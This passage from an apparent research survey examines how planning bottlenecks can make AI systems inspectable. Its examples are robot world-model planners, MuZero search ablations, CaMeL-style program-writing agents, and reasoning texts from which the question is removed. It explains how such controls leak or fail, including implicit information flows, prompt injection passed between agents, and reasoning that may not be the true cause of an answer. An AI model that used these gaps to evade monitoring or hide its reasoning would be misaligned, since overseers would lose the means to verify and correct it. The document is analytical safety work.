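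A robot can display a sensible plan at every step and never carry it out. Suppose it can travel one metre per block, the goal is three metres away, and a plan has four blocks. If the optimiser penalises only the distance left at the end of the plan, "wait, drive, drive, drive" and "drive, drive, drive, wait" both have a penalty of zero. If the search returns the first plan, the robot waits for one block, replans from the same spot, and may get the same plan every time, so that it never moves. Adding up the squared distance to the goal after each block removes the tie. With equal weights, the plan that waits first has a penalty of $9+4+1+0=14$, and the plan that drives first has a penalty of $4+1+0+0=5$.

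The wiring's guarantee therefore covers one block of actions at a time. On Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a marked position, a block of five actions lasts half a second. No person can approve plans that quickly, so a program has to check them. A rule about where the robot may end up has to hold for each block of actions separately.

A designer could also make the robot execute the entire approved plan, but on Push-T the robot would then act without feedback for two and a half seconds. A compromise is to let the robot replan freely as long as the new plan stays close to the approved one, and to stop it for new approval otherwise. The designer then has to choose how far the two plans may differ.

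*AdaJEPA* makes the later steps of a plan even less certain, because its world model changes while the robot works. After each block of actions, the system compares the predicted state with the observed state and adjusts the last layers of the encoder and the predictor. This helps when the surroundings differ from the training data, and it nearly doubled the success rate on objects with unfamiliar shapes. But nobody has inspected the updated world model that produces the next plan. Reproducing a decision later requires the exact weights used to make it.

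### When a policy supplies the candidates

CEM starts by sampling actions at random, and most random commands to a robot arm achieve nothing. In Transport, a simulated task in which two arms pass an object, each action consists of 14 numbers. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) reports that CEM with an earlier world model succeeded in 2.8% of attempts at this task. When Hegde and colleagues searched over raw motor commands, success fell to between 3 and 8% with every world model. They trained on only about 200 human demonstrations per task, and they attribute the low success rates to the search exploiting the resulting errors in the model.

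The usual remedy is to have a learned policy generate the candidates. The policy takes the camera image as input and outputs, say, 64 action sequences similar to those in its training data. The world model then only has to rank them and perhaps improve them a little.

This is still a planning bottleneck, but the planner now contains a direct policy that may determine nearly all of the plan. With a single candidate, the world model has nothing to rank and could be removed without changing any action. With 64 candidates, choosing one adds at most 6 bits, since $2^6 = 64$, and the rest of the information in the plan comes from the policy. Further rounds of search can add more, depending on how far they are allowed to move from the policy's suggestions.

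Changing the cost function may not change the robot's behaviour if the planner only compares routes suggested by a trained policy. Suppose the warehouse operator adds a penalty for driving through aisle B, where people now work. A planner that searches freely can find another route. But a policy trained on recordings of drivers who always took aisle B may suggest 64 routes that all go through it, and the penalty then raises all 64 costs without changing which is lowest. The operator can read the new rule in the cost function's code, but the robot still drives through aisle B. LeCun's claim that such agents are safe by design assumes that the search includes real alternatives.

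### What search contributed to MuZero

Researchers first examined this division of labour closely in MuZero, a DeepMind system that matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi and set records on Atari video games. MuZero combines a learned world model, a policy and a value network, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. The world model learns to predict only rewards, values and the policy's outputs, not images.

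MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible action sequences, one simulation at a time. At each branching point $z$, the search follows the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average result of the simulations that took this action, $N$ is the number of those simulations, and $c$ is about 1.25. $\pi(a \mid z)$ is the probability the policy gives to the action, called the *policy prior*. After 50 simulations, an untried action with a prior of 50% gets a bonus of 4.4, and an untried action with a prior of 1% gets 0.09. The search can override the policy if the results are clear enough, but it may never try an action with a low prior. MuZero picks its move according to how often the search visited each action.

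In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed search from different parts of MuZero and tested the resulting versions on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. The table's scores are scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the complete MuZero gets 100.

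| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (the model looks one step ahead during training) | 46.7 |
| Only to compute what the policy should learn | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both purposes during training, but not afterwards | 90.3 |
| During training and afterwards | 100 |

The agent in the fourth row acts directly from its policy, without planning during play, and keeps nine tenths of the performance. Search helped mostly during training, because the policy learns by imitating the search results. In a second comparison, searching during play added 7.4 points, with the benefit concentrated in Go and in Acrobot, a swinging two-part pendulum.

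The search tree may not show an inspector the full reason for a move. A finished MuZero agent may choose a move because thousands of searches during training favoured similar moves. Those searches shaped the policy's weights, but the tree for the current move doesn't contain them.

More search didn't reliably improve scores. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points below the median at the normal setting. Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned world model with each game's exact simulator, but the median gain was only about 2 points. The score more than doubled in Ms. Pacman, but there the simulator revealed information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts become dangerous again.

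Hamrick and colleagues then removed the policy's guidance by using a breadth-first search, which ignores the prior and tries all actions evenly. In Sokoban, five steps of this search are enough to try each possible first action once and take the one with the highest estimated value. The resulting player was much worse than the policy without any search. The same happened with the exact simulator, so errors in the world model can't have been the only cause. They suspect that the value network misjudged where unusual actions lead because the agent rarely took them in the games the network learned from.

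### Search without the policy prior

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested MuZero's world model on its own. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where a cart balances a pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the model's predictions of total reward for many action sequences with the true totals. The predictions were accurate for one or two steps and got worse for longer sequences. They were also worse for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose, which makes sense because the agent's own play had supplied the training data.

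A model of this kind can't identify good actions that the agent has rarely tried. This limits a search that uses the model, because any much better strategy probably involves such actions.

To test how much the model alone could contribute to planning, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search and estimated values by playing random actions in the model. They ran this search with the policy prior and with a uniform prior, which treats all actions alike. They also ran both versions with the true rules of the game in place of the learned model.

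With the uniform prior, planning with the learned model was somewhat useful in Cart Pole, though far less than planning with the true rules, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy prior, search with enough simulations did modestly better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but search with the learned model never did better in Breakout.

The Breakout result applies to this stripped-down search. The complete MuZero, with its value network, substantially outperformed its own policy in all three environments throughout training. The full search therefore helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the world model and how much from the value network.

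He and colleagues also explain why the prior helps so much. In Cart Pole, early in training, they measured the model's errors along the sequences that the search explored, and found smaller errors with the policy prior than with the uniform prior. The prior therefore saves time by pointing to good moves and also keeps the search in the region where the model is more accurate. They demonstrated this directly in only one simple environment, but it agrees with their finding in all three environments that unlikely sequences have larger errors. An engineer therefore can't make the search more independent of the policy just by weakening the prior, because the search would then rely on predictions that are more often wrong.

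### Planners that sample from a learned policy

The robot planners of 2026 have the same structure, with continuous motor commands in place of game moves. In the system of Fu and colleagues, a policy and a world model share one network of about 17 million parameters. The policy suggests several sequences. The planner then adjusts every number in them in the direction that lowers the predicted cost, usually for five small steps, while minimising

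$$\lVert \hat z_H - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2 + 0.01\,\lVert A - A_{\text{sample}} \rVert^2$$

$A$ is the adjusted sequence and $A_{\text{sample}}$ is the policy's original suggestion, so the second term penalises departures from that suggestion. At the end, the planner compares all versions, including the unadjusted ones, by the first term alone, and the robot executes the first five actions of the version with the lowest value.

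The Nvidia planner, whose world model is also called LeWAM, uses a different method to keep the search closer to the policy. Its policy is a flow-matching network that turns a random noise vector into a block of actions. The same noise in the same situation always gives the same actions, so Hegde and colleagues search over the noise, a method they call diffusion steering. CEM or MPPI generates noise vectors, the policy turns them into actions, and the world model scores the result. In the first round, this amounts to sampling 64 action blocks from the policy and ranking them.

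Later rounds could produce noise outside the range the policy was trained on. A random vector of $A$ numbers nearly always has a length close to $\sqrt{A}$, but the average of several elites is much shorter. Hegde and colleagues therefore rescale each proposal to length $\sqrt{A}$ before the policy uses it. Without rescaling, the success rate on Can, a task in which an arm has to move a can, fell from 78.8% to 23%.

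Both groups measured what happens when the robot follows the policy without any search.

| Planner | Task | Policy alone (% success) | Policy with search (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Push-T | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| Fu and colleagues | Cube | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fu and colleagues | Scene | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Fu and colleagues | Puzzle | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Hegde and colleagues | Lift | 94.0 | 97.6 |
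| Hegde and colleagues | Can | 82.8 | 78.8 |
| Hegde and colleagues | Square | 80.4 | 87.2 |

Search raised the average success rate of Fu and colleagues' system from 86.7% to 91.5%, so most of its successes would have happened without any planning. The improvement is large on Push-T, but the difference on Puzzle and Can is smaller than the variation between runs. Sampling more than eight candidates on Push-T brought no consistent benefit.

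Fu and colleagues also ran the opposite test, removing the policy and using CEM to plan with their world model. CEM solved 84% of Push-T tasks, about as many as the policy did alone. On this task the world model evidently contributes something of its own, and the two parts together do better than either alone. On Cube, CEM reached 86%, though the policy did not need planning there.

These figures still don't show how often the search changed the robot's actions. On Cube, the success rate would be 100% whether the search replaced every action with an equally good one or replaced none.

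In the Nvidia system, the policy doesn't receive the goal, so the goal can affect the action only through the search. In the system of Fu and colleagues, both the planner and the policy receive the goal image. If someone swaps the goal and that robot behaves differently, the policy alone may be responsible, so the test doesn't show whether the planner contributed.

### Recording how much the search decided

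For MuZero, He and colleagues compared the policy's probabilities with the share of visits each action received in the search. One of their measures, the total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the policy gives three actions 70, 20 and 10%, and the search visits them 60, 35 and 5% of the time, the total variation is $\tfrac12(0.10+0.15+0.05)=0.15$. This means the search has moved 15% of the probability from the first and third actions to the second.

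A low value may mean that the search evaluated the alternatives and its result agreed with the policy, or that it barely explored them because the prior controls which actions it visits. Repeating the search with a uniform prior can help distinguish these cases, but only if the world model is good enough for an unguided search to give meaningful results.

With continuous actions, an engineer first has to sort plans into a few kinds. Fu and colleagues trained their policy on a small navigation task where half of the demonstrations went through an upper door and half through a lower one, and the policy learned to use both. Suppose an engineer reruns one planning step 100 times with new random numbers. If the policy suggests the upper door half the time and the planner picks it in 95 of the 100 runs, the total variation distance between the policy's suggestions and the planner's choices is 0.45,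 and the search has clearly determined which door is used. The distance between the planner's route and a random suggestion from the policy wouldn't show this, because two of the policy's own suggestions are just as far apart whenever they use different doors.

Fu and colleagues also trained a simpler policy that always gives a single output, the average of what it has learned. It mostly headed for the lower door and sometimes hit the wall. A planner that samples only small variations of that output can't choose the upper door, however good its world model is.

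To make such tests possible afterwards, the robot has to store the following for every decision:

- the camera image, the goal image, the random seeds and the version of the network weights;
- the policy's original suggestions with their costs, before any refinement;
- the sequence that the planner selected, and the part that the robot executed;
- the difference between the predicted state and the state that the encoder computes from the next image.

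The goal image belongs on the list because a person doesn't always choose it. At each decision in the Nvidia experiments, the system uses a learned encoder to find the moment in a recorded demonstration that most resembles the present situation, and takes the frame 25 steps later as its goal. An overseer can still look at this frame, because it is an ordinary picture.

An engineer can keep the stored suggestions fixed and shuffle their costs at random. If the robot would usually have done the same kind of thing with the shuffled costs, the policy determined the choice. Keeping the suggestions fixed also lets the engineer change the goal in the cost function alone, even if the policy sees the goal.

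The prediction error shows whether the ranking is reliable. If the best two plans differ in cost by 0.02 and the model's errors typically change a cost by 0.5, the choice between them is nearly random, even though the record shows a clear winner. The robot can measure this error only for the actions it executes, because rejected plans produce no next image to compare with the prediction.

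## Plans written as programs and run by an interpreter

When a plan is a program, an ordinary interpreter can execute it, and a reader can learn much more from a line such as `send_email(...)` than from a list of wheel speeds. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025. It is meant for language-model agents that read emails, files and web pages and act through *tools*, functions that do things such as send an email or book a hotel. In most such agents, the same model reads the emails and chooses the actions, so a sentence in an email can change what the agent does. CaMeL has a model write the whole program before the agent reads anything.

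### How CaMeL handles a request

According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter to handle a request such as "Send the notes in meeting_notes.txt to the person named in the file".

1. The planning model receives the request and descriptions of the available tools, but no files or emails. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, without features such as open-ended `while` loops.
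2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores their results in variables, which the planning model never sees.
3. Where the program needs something from free text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, which has no tools. This reading model returns a value of the type the program specifies, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Before a tool call, a short function called a policy inspects the arguments and their labels and allows or refuses the call.

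For this request, the program might be:

```python
notes = read_file("meeting_notes.txt")
person = ask_reader("Who should get these notes?", notes, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=person, subject="Meeting notes", body=notes)
```

Suppose the file contains Julie's address. If the policy requires that the recipient be allowed to read the notes, the interpreter checks whether Julie is on the list of readers attached to `notes` and sends the email if she is. If the policy requires that the address come from the user, the interpreter refuses to send the email, even though the user asked for it.

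The planning model has to write code that processes tool results before it has seen them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that their agents needed tool descriptions specifying the exact format of every tool's output to reach reasonable success rates.

### What run-time data can change

Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's main guarantee *control-flow integrity*. The agent's tool calls stay within a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Data the agent reads at run time can determine which of the program's existing branches run, but can't add new ones. Whatever meeting_notes.txt contains, the agent will read one file and send at most one email. It can't delete the file, because the program contains no call to delete anything.

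The file still determines the email's recipient and contents. If the program looped over a list of people in the file and emailed each one, the file would also determine the number of emails. The guarantee covers which lines the program contains, not how many times each one runs.

In CaMeL, the surroundings affect the execution but not the planning, which is nearly the reverse of the plan-only warehouse robot. The action therefore still depends on the observations even once the plan is known. The program fixes a set of possible action sequences, and run-time values determine which one is carried out. Those values are a side path, but an unusually visible one, because the program shows where each value enters and often its type. A yes-or-no answer can carry one bit, a choice among eight tags can carry three, and the text of an email can carry thousands.

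### Making the labels precise

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, define mathematically what such labels guarantee. They add operations for conversing with a language model to a lambda calculus, a minimal programming language built from functions. In their examples, a label is a set that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret. A result computed from an untrusted web page and a secret account balance has both in its label.

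The conversation with the model has a label too. Once the model reads an untrusted email, the conversation is labeled U, and so is everything computed by code the model writes in it afterwards. Tools that require trusted input will then reject those results. This is why CaMeL needs a planning model that hasn't read the email. In the calculus, a program can also copy the conversation, clear the copy and have the model read the email there, which leaves the main conversation's label unchanged.

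Labels are easy to get wrong because a line that does *not* run can also reveal something. Garby and colleagues show this for CaMeL with a classic example, which works like this:

```python
large = True
small = True
if balance > 10000: small = False
if small: large = False
if large: send_email(to=newsletter, body="Hello")
```

| Step | Balance of 20,000 | Balance of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| `if balance > 10000` | `small` becomes false and secret | Nothing happens, so `small` stays true and public |
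| `if small` | Nothing happens, so `large` stays true and public | `large` becomes false and stays public |
| `if large` | The email goes out | No email goes out |

The variable `large` is labeled public in both runs, yet it reveals whether the balance exceeds 10,000. CaMeL doesn't detect this leak because it changes a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. The calculus prevents the leak by stopping any program before it changes public state inside a branch that depends on a secret. That rule would stop the left-hand run at its first step.

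Stopping also reveals that the balance was large. Most guarantees about information flow, including the one in the calculus, allow this. Garby and colleagues object that CaMeL's loop for retrying failed programs runs outside the part that tracks labels, so the same small leak can recur at every attempt.

Their main theorem compares two runs whose inputs differ only in values that a given observer may not see. Because the language model's answers are random, each run has a probability for every visible result $q$. Call these probabilities $\mu_0(q)$ and $\mu_1(q)$. They add up to less than 1 if the program sometimes fails to finish. According to the theorem, there is always a third set of probabilities $\omega$ with

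$$\mu_0(q) \le \omega(q), \qquad \mu_1(q) \le \omega(q), \qquad \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1$$

Suppose one run gives "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with 0.3, and the other gives 0.4 for each. Then $\omega$ can be 0.5 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", which adds up to 0.9, so the theorem allows this pair. It rules out a pair with 0.9 and 0.1 in one run and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other, because $\omega$ would have to add up to at least 1.8. If both runs always finish, their probabilities must be identical. Otherwise, they can differ only by a limited amount:

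$$\tfrac12\sum_q |\mu_0(q)-\mu_1(q)| \;\le\; \tfrac12(d_0+d_1)$$

Here $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the probabilities that each run fails to finish. In the permitted example, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.2.

For an observer who sees only trusted values, this means changing an untrusted email can't change the trusted results, though it may affect whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the calculus, including programs that write and run other programs, and Garby and colleagues checked the proof in the Lean proof assistant. The theorem takes the initial labels as given, so it doesn't protect against a web page being labeled as trusted by mistake.

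Some requests, such as the one to email the person named in the file, need an exception. For these, the calculus has an instruction, `endorse`, that relabels an untrusted value as trusted, and a second theorem shows that using it can't release secrets. An auditor can search a program for `endorse`. But in the agent that Garby and colleagues built, the planning model writes the endorsements itself, so somebody still has to judge whether each one is justified.

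They also reran CaMeL on 16 simulated banking tasks, three times each. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 66.7% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5, but with them on it completed 37.5% with each model. Their own agent completed 75% and 64.6% with its label checks on, but it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. With so few tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, so a comparison between the two systems means little. There is better evidence that CaMeL's policies reduce the number of runs it completes, since the drop of about 30 points appeared with both models.

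### When a program calls another agent

Larger systems often have one agent that delegates work to others. Its program might contain this line:

```python
message_agent(f"Send this summary to Julie: {summary}")
```

The second agent treats the whole string as a request from its user, so its planning model reads the summary. If the summary came from a database, text from the database can affect which lines the second agent's program contains. The guarantee still holds for each agent separately, but not for the system as a whole. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any system with at least two agents and one tool with untrusted output, some request will cause this. The proof assumes that a user can ask an agent to pass any tool's result on to any other tool or agent.

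Their remedy is to split the call into an instruction, such as "Send the given text to Julie", and a set of variables that the second planning model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. A reader could then, in principle, replace every call to another agent with that agent's program and get one large program for the whole system.

The team tested this on 112 professional tasks from AssetOpsBench, with a language model judging success. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Splitting the calls lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. No policies were active in these runs, so the losses come from having to write the program in advance. The banking results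 suggest that policies can reduce the success rate even more.

### Programs that operate a computer

An agent that operates a computer through its screen has to deal with unexpected windows, moved buttons and pages that load slowly, whereas sending an email takes one call to a tool with a known format. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that work through the screen. Their planning model has no access to the screen, so its plan has to cover whatever might appear there.

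The planner is instructed to write programs that repeat three steps. The program first asks a perception model to describe the screen. It then has a model compare the description with an expectation, such as "a website is open", and return OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. Depending on the answer, the program clicks, types or tries something else. On 60 tasks, the first-attempt success rate was 41.7% with these instructions and 6.7% without them.

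They also make the programs much longer. The table compares average programs for AgentDojo, a set of office tasks with tools like `send_email`, and for OSWorld, a set of tasks in desktop applications.

| | Office tools (AgentDojo) | Desktop, without the instructions | Desktop, with the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls in the program | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
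| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's answer at run time | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

About half of the tool calls in these desktop programs are fallbacks that don't run on a given occasion.

One task was to browse the natural products database, starting from drugs.com. The planning model, GPT-5, wrote a program with separate branches for an open website, an empty browser window and the bare desktop. Before choosing a branch, the program looks for a cookie notice and tries four descriptions of the button that closes it. If a website is open, the program uses the site's search box, and if the result looks irrelevant, it searches the web.

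### What a reader of such a program has approved

A reader who approves this program knows every text it can type, because the search terms are in the code. The reader also knows which operations it can perform and in what orders, but not which order will occur. If 24 branches could each go either way independently, there would be $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, combinations. Many can't occur because some branches lie inside others, while loops add further possibilities. The planning model has left these choices to models that will make them later, based on screens the reader hasn't seen.

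The program also leaves the effect of each click open. The tool name in `send_email(to=person)` shows what kind of action will follow, but Foerster and colleagues point out that the same click command could log in, delete data or open another site, depending on what is under the pointer. The program describes the intended button, and the perception model turns that description into a position on the screen. If the model interprets the screen incorrectly, the interpreter takes a wrong branch or clicks in the wrong place, even though it follows the program exactly.

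So the reader has approved only what the program will do *if* the perception model answers correctly each time. The reader can still rule out any action that appears on no branch. But reading 213 lines may well take longer than doing the task by hand, and having approved an earlier program for the same task helps little. When Foerster and colleagues had the planning model write several programs for one task, the programs shared almost no complete paths. Their average similarity was 0.044 on a scale from 0 (no shared paths) to 1 (identical sets of paths), compared with 0.393 for the office tasks.

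The team also tried a version based on another system, Fides, in which the planning model writes one line at a time. To make this workable, they let the model see the results of the yes-or-no checks. This version succeeded in 33.3% of first attempts on the 60 tasks, somewhat less often than the version with a complete program. It also produces no complete plan that a reader could approve in advance.

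Foerster and colleagues measured how much planning in advance reduces performance. They took the tasks that an unconstrained agent had solved in one attempt of at most 15 steps, then used the same model as the perception model for a program written in advance.

| Model | Tasks solved without the constraint | Share of these solved by the first program (%) | Share solved by at least one of five programs (%) |
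|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 41.7 | 65.0 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 28.9 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4 | 56.9 |

The paper's headline claim, that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, uses the last figure for Claude. That figure is based on five attempts per task and assumes that something can recognise the successful one. On a real computer, a failed attempt may already have changed files or settings. With one attempt, Claude retained 28%. That figure somewhat exaggerates the loss, because an unconstrained agent wouldn't solve all 109 tasks a second time either.

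The reported gain of up to 19% for small models has a similar problem, since it compares three attempts with one. On all 339 tasks that software can score properly, UI-TARS solved 60 alone and 51 when constrained by the first program written for it. The loss is modest, but it occurred even though a much larger model wrote the programs.

The planning model seems to matter more than the perception model. On the same 60 tasks, the three perception models scored between 65 and 68% with five attempts. On a set of 17 tasks, changing the planning model raised the number solved from 4 to 12. Better planning models may therefore reduce the loss, as they appeared to do in the multi-agent tests.

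### Checking every branch before the program runs

A person can't follow millions of combinations, but a model checker can examine every path through a simplified version of a program. CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built, does this before the interpreter makes any tool call. It converts the program into a finite set of states, roughly one for each step, with arrows for the possible next steps. At each state it records which tool the program calls, which tools it has already called, and whether each argument comes from a trusted source. A checker called nuXmv then tests rules such as

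$$\mathrm{AG}(\textit{send email} \Rightarrow \textit{recipient trusted})$$

AG means "at every point on every path". The program for the meeting notes breaks this rule because the recipient's address comes from the reading model. CaMeLoT would describe the offending path to the planning model and ask for a corrected program. No correction can succeed, because the address exists only in the file. The user would have to supply the address or someone would have to relax the rule, but nothing has been sent yet.

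CaMeLoT can also check rules about the order of steps, which CaMeL's policies can't easily express because they apply to one call at a time. In a simulated security centre, the rules included confirming which computer is affected before disconnecting it, and eventually resolving or escalating every ticket. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven faulty programs, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had deliberately chosen mostly rules that CaMeL can't check, so the test shows what CaMeLoT can express but gives little evidence of how often it would help.

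Some facts, such as who currently has access to a file, aren't available until the program runs. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of 28 CaMeL policies on where data may come from. Leaving aside 22 tasks where the program failed to do what the user wanted under both systems, the two agreed in 59 of 75 cases. In 9 cases only CaMeL blocked the program, and in 7 only CaMeLoT did. At least some of those 7 are probably false alarms, because CaMeLoT treats a source as untrusted when it can't tell in advance whether the source is trusted.

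The simplified version also leaves out the conditions on branches and loops. Suppose a program contains "if the computer is important, ask for approval" and later "if the computer is important, disconnect it". The checker also checks a path that skips the request and still disconnects the computer, although the real program can't do this. Checking such paths causes false alarms, but it also ensures that a program that passes obeys the rule whichever way its branches go.

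The checker also has no information about what a tool does internally. One rule in the security centre requires the program to request approval before it disconnects a computer. The program given as the correct example requests approval and then disconnects the computer without checking the answer. This satisfies the rule, which only concerns whether the request was made. Whether the program is safe depends on whether the approval tool itself halts everything after a refusal.

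Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT on tools whose names describe their effects. Foerster and colleagues' desktop programs would be harder to check. A rule could require the program to examine the screen before every click, and the checker could confirm this for all 40 branches. But it couldn't rule out a click that deletes a file, because the program contains only a description of each button, and the perception model finds the button's position at run time.

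## Plans written as text or video and decoded into actions

Many plans are paragraphs of reasoning or generated videos of the robot doing its job. A learned network has to work out the action, because no interpreter fixes in advance what each part of such a plan does. Whether the plan determines the action depends on what other inputs the network receives.

### Answering without the question

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built a bottleneck of this kind for a language model that answers questions. The model reads a question and writes a reasoning text of limited length, between 50 and 150 tokens depending on the task. It then has to answer from that text alone, without the question. A "Markovian" process is one whose next step depends only on its present state, which here is the text. The figures below come from the version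 in the proceedings of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

Let $q$ be the question, $c$ the text and $a$ the correct answer. The same network, with weights $\theta$, writes the text with probability $u_\theta(c \mid q)$ and gives the correct answer with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid c)$. A frozen copy of the original network writes its own text $c'$ and answers from it with probability $\pi'(a \mid c')$. The reward for a text is

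$$R_\theta(c) = \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid c) - \ln \pi'(a \mid c')$$

If the frozen copy gives the correct answer a probability of 10% and the trained network gives it 60%, the reward is $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$. Apart from some rescaling of rewards within each batch, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim u_\theta}\big[R_\theta(c)\big] - 0.1\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(u_\theta \,\|\, u'\big)$$

The second term penalises texts that the frozen copy would be unlikely to generate, which discourages the network from developing a private code.

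Because the network both writes and reads the text, the gradient of the average reward has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R_\theta] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(c)\, \nabla \ln u_\theta(c \mid q) + \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid c)\big]$$

The left part makes useful texts more likely, and the right part makes the network better at answering from them. Training both together could produce a code shared by the writer and the reader. When Viteri and colleagues removed the right part, the average score fell by 4.6 points, although the score on GSM8K rose.

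The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is for a variant that went through the same training but kept the question while answering.

| Task | Before training (% correct) | Trained to answer from the text alone (% correct) | Trained to answer from question and text (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
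| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic stories) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Mean | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 |

Removing the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average. The drop is clear on MMLU and GSM8K, and the differences on the other three tasks are within the margins of error.

The large gains over the untrained model are weaker evidence about the bottleneck, because much of the improvement probably comes from learning to use a short text at all. MMLU questions have four options, so the untrained model's score of 21.4% is below the 25% expected from guessing. In one example with fifteen numbers, it filled its text with general advice about addition without adding the numbers. The training also doesn't work on every task. It raised Qwen3 4B from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K, but only from 0% to 0.5% on the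 sums.

### Damaging the text and changing its reader

Viteri and colleagues then damaged the texts in five ways, such as deleting random tokens or cutting off the end, and at five strengths. On ARC-Challenge, the model without the question lost 25.0 points more than the variant that kept it. The extra loss was 11.2 points on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU.

This is roughly what one would expect from the wiring, since a model that receives only the text has no other input. The variant that kept the question is more informative, because it shows that a side path can be open and still carry little of what the answer needs. That variant could often answer ARC-Challenge questions correctly from a badly damaged text, but it could not do the same with the sums. There, replacing 20% of the characters eliminated about half of the correct answers in both models, and the variant with the question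 did slightly worse.

In another test, Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 estimated the probability of the correct answer from Llama's GSM8K texts. As Llama's training went on, these models too assigned the correct answer a higher probability. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could hardly decipher a sophisticated code, so the texts evidently carry much of their information in ordinary language. They could still contain other information that only Llama uses. Also, if a text ends by stating the correct answer, such as "The answer is 761", almost any model would assign that answer a high probability, whatever the earlier sentences contain.

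### Whether the written steps did the work

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) separates two properties of a reasoning text. The text is *sufficient* if, once it is known, the question gives no further information about the answer. It is *causally important* if the answer still depends on the text once the question is known. Deleting the question guarantees that the question has no further influence on the model's answer, but doesn't show that the model found the answer by following the steps in the text.

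The model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a plausible derivation, as Viteri and colleagues acknowledge. The final answer would still depend on the text, but only because the text already contained it. A person checking the derivation would be checking steps the model hadn't used to find the answer.

A length limit also allows the opposite arrangement, in which the text copies the question and leaves the calculation to the answering step. In one GSM8K problem, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference. The problem takes roughly 40 tokens, so a text could repeat it word for word within the 100-token limit. In this case, the trained model did write out the calculation, dividing 120 by 10 and subtracting the result from 120 to get 108.

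For some problems, a model can't work out the answer before it writes. A transformer can do only a limited number of consecutive operations in one pass, and it gets around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them again. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) studies "maximally serial" tasks, which a fixed number of passes can't solve. It proves that replacing the model's text with text that doesn't depend on what the model wrote lowers accuracy to what a few passes can achieve, however the model was trained.

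*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports experiments with 25 models on tasks that require serial computation. Every capable model performed at chance without written steps. The experimenters also replaced one step in a model's own text with a wrong but valid one and let the model continue. Models that were better at the steps relied more on the text, with a correlation of 0.99.

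Multiple-choice science questions probably don't have this structure, and the steps written for them don't always affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how likely the final answer was after each step of a reasoning text. The probability often jumped to a high value in a single step, well before the end, and stayed there. Stopping at that point shortened the texts by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. Those models still had access to the question, but Markovian texts can also contain passages that don't affect the answer. In one of the sums, Llama reached the total of 761 and then filled the remaining space with a meaningless remark.

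### Hiding the question instead of deleting it

An alternative is to leave the question in the transformer's memory and block access to it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, do this in two stages. They first train the model on four kinds of example:

- the original question with its reasoning and answer;
- the same question with different reasoning that leads to a different answer;
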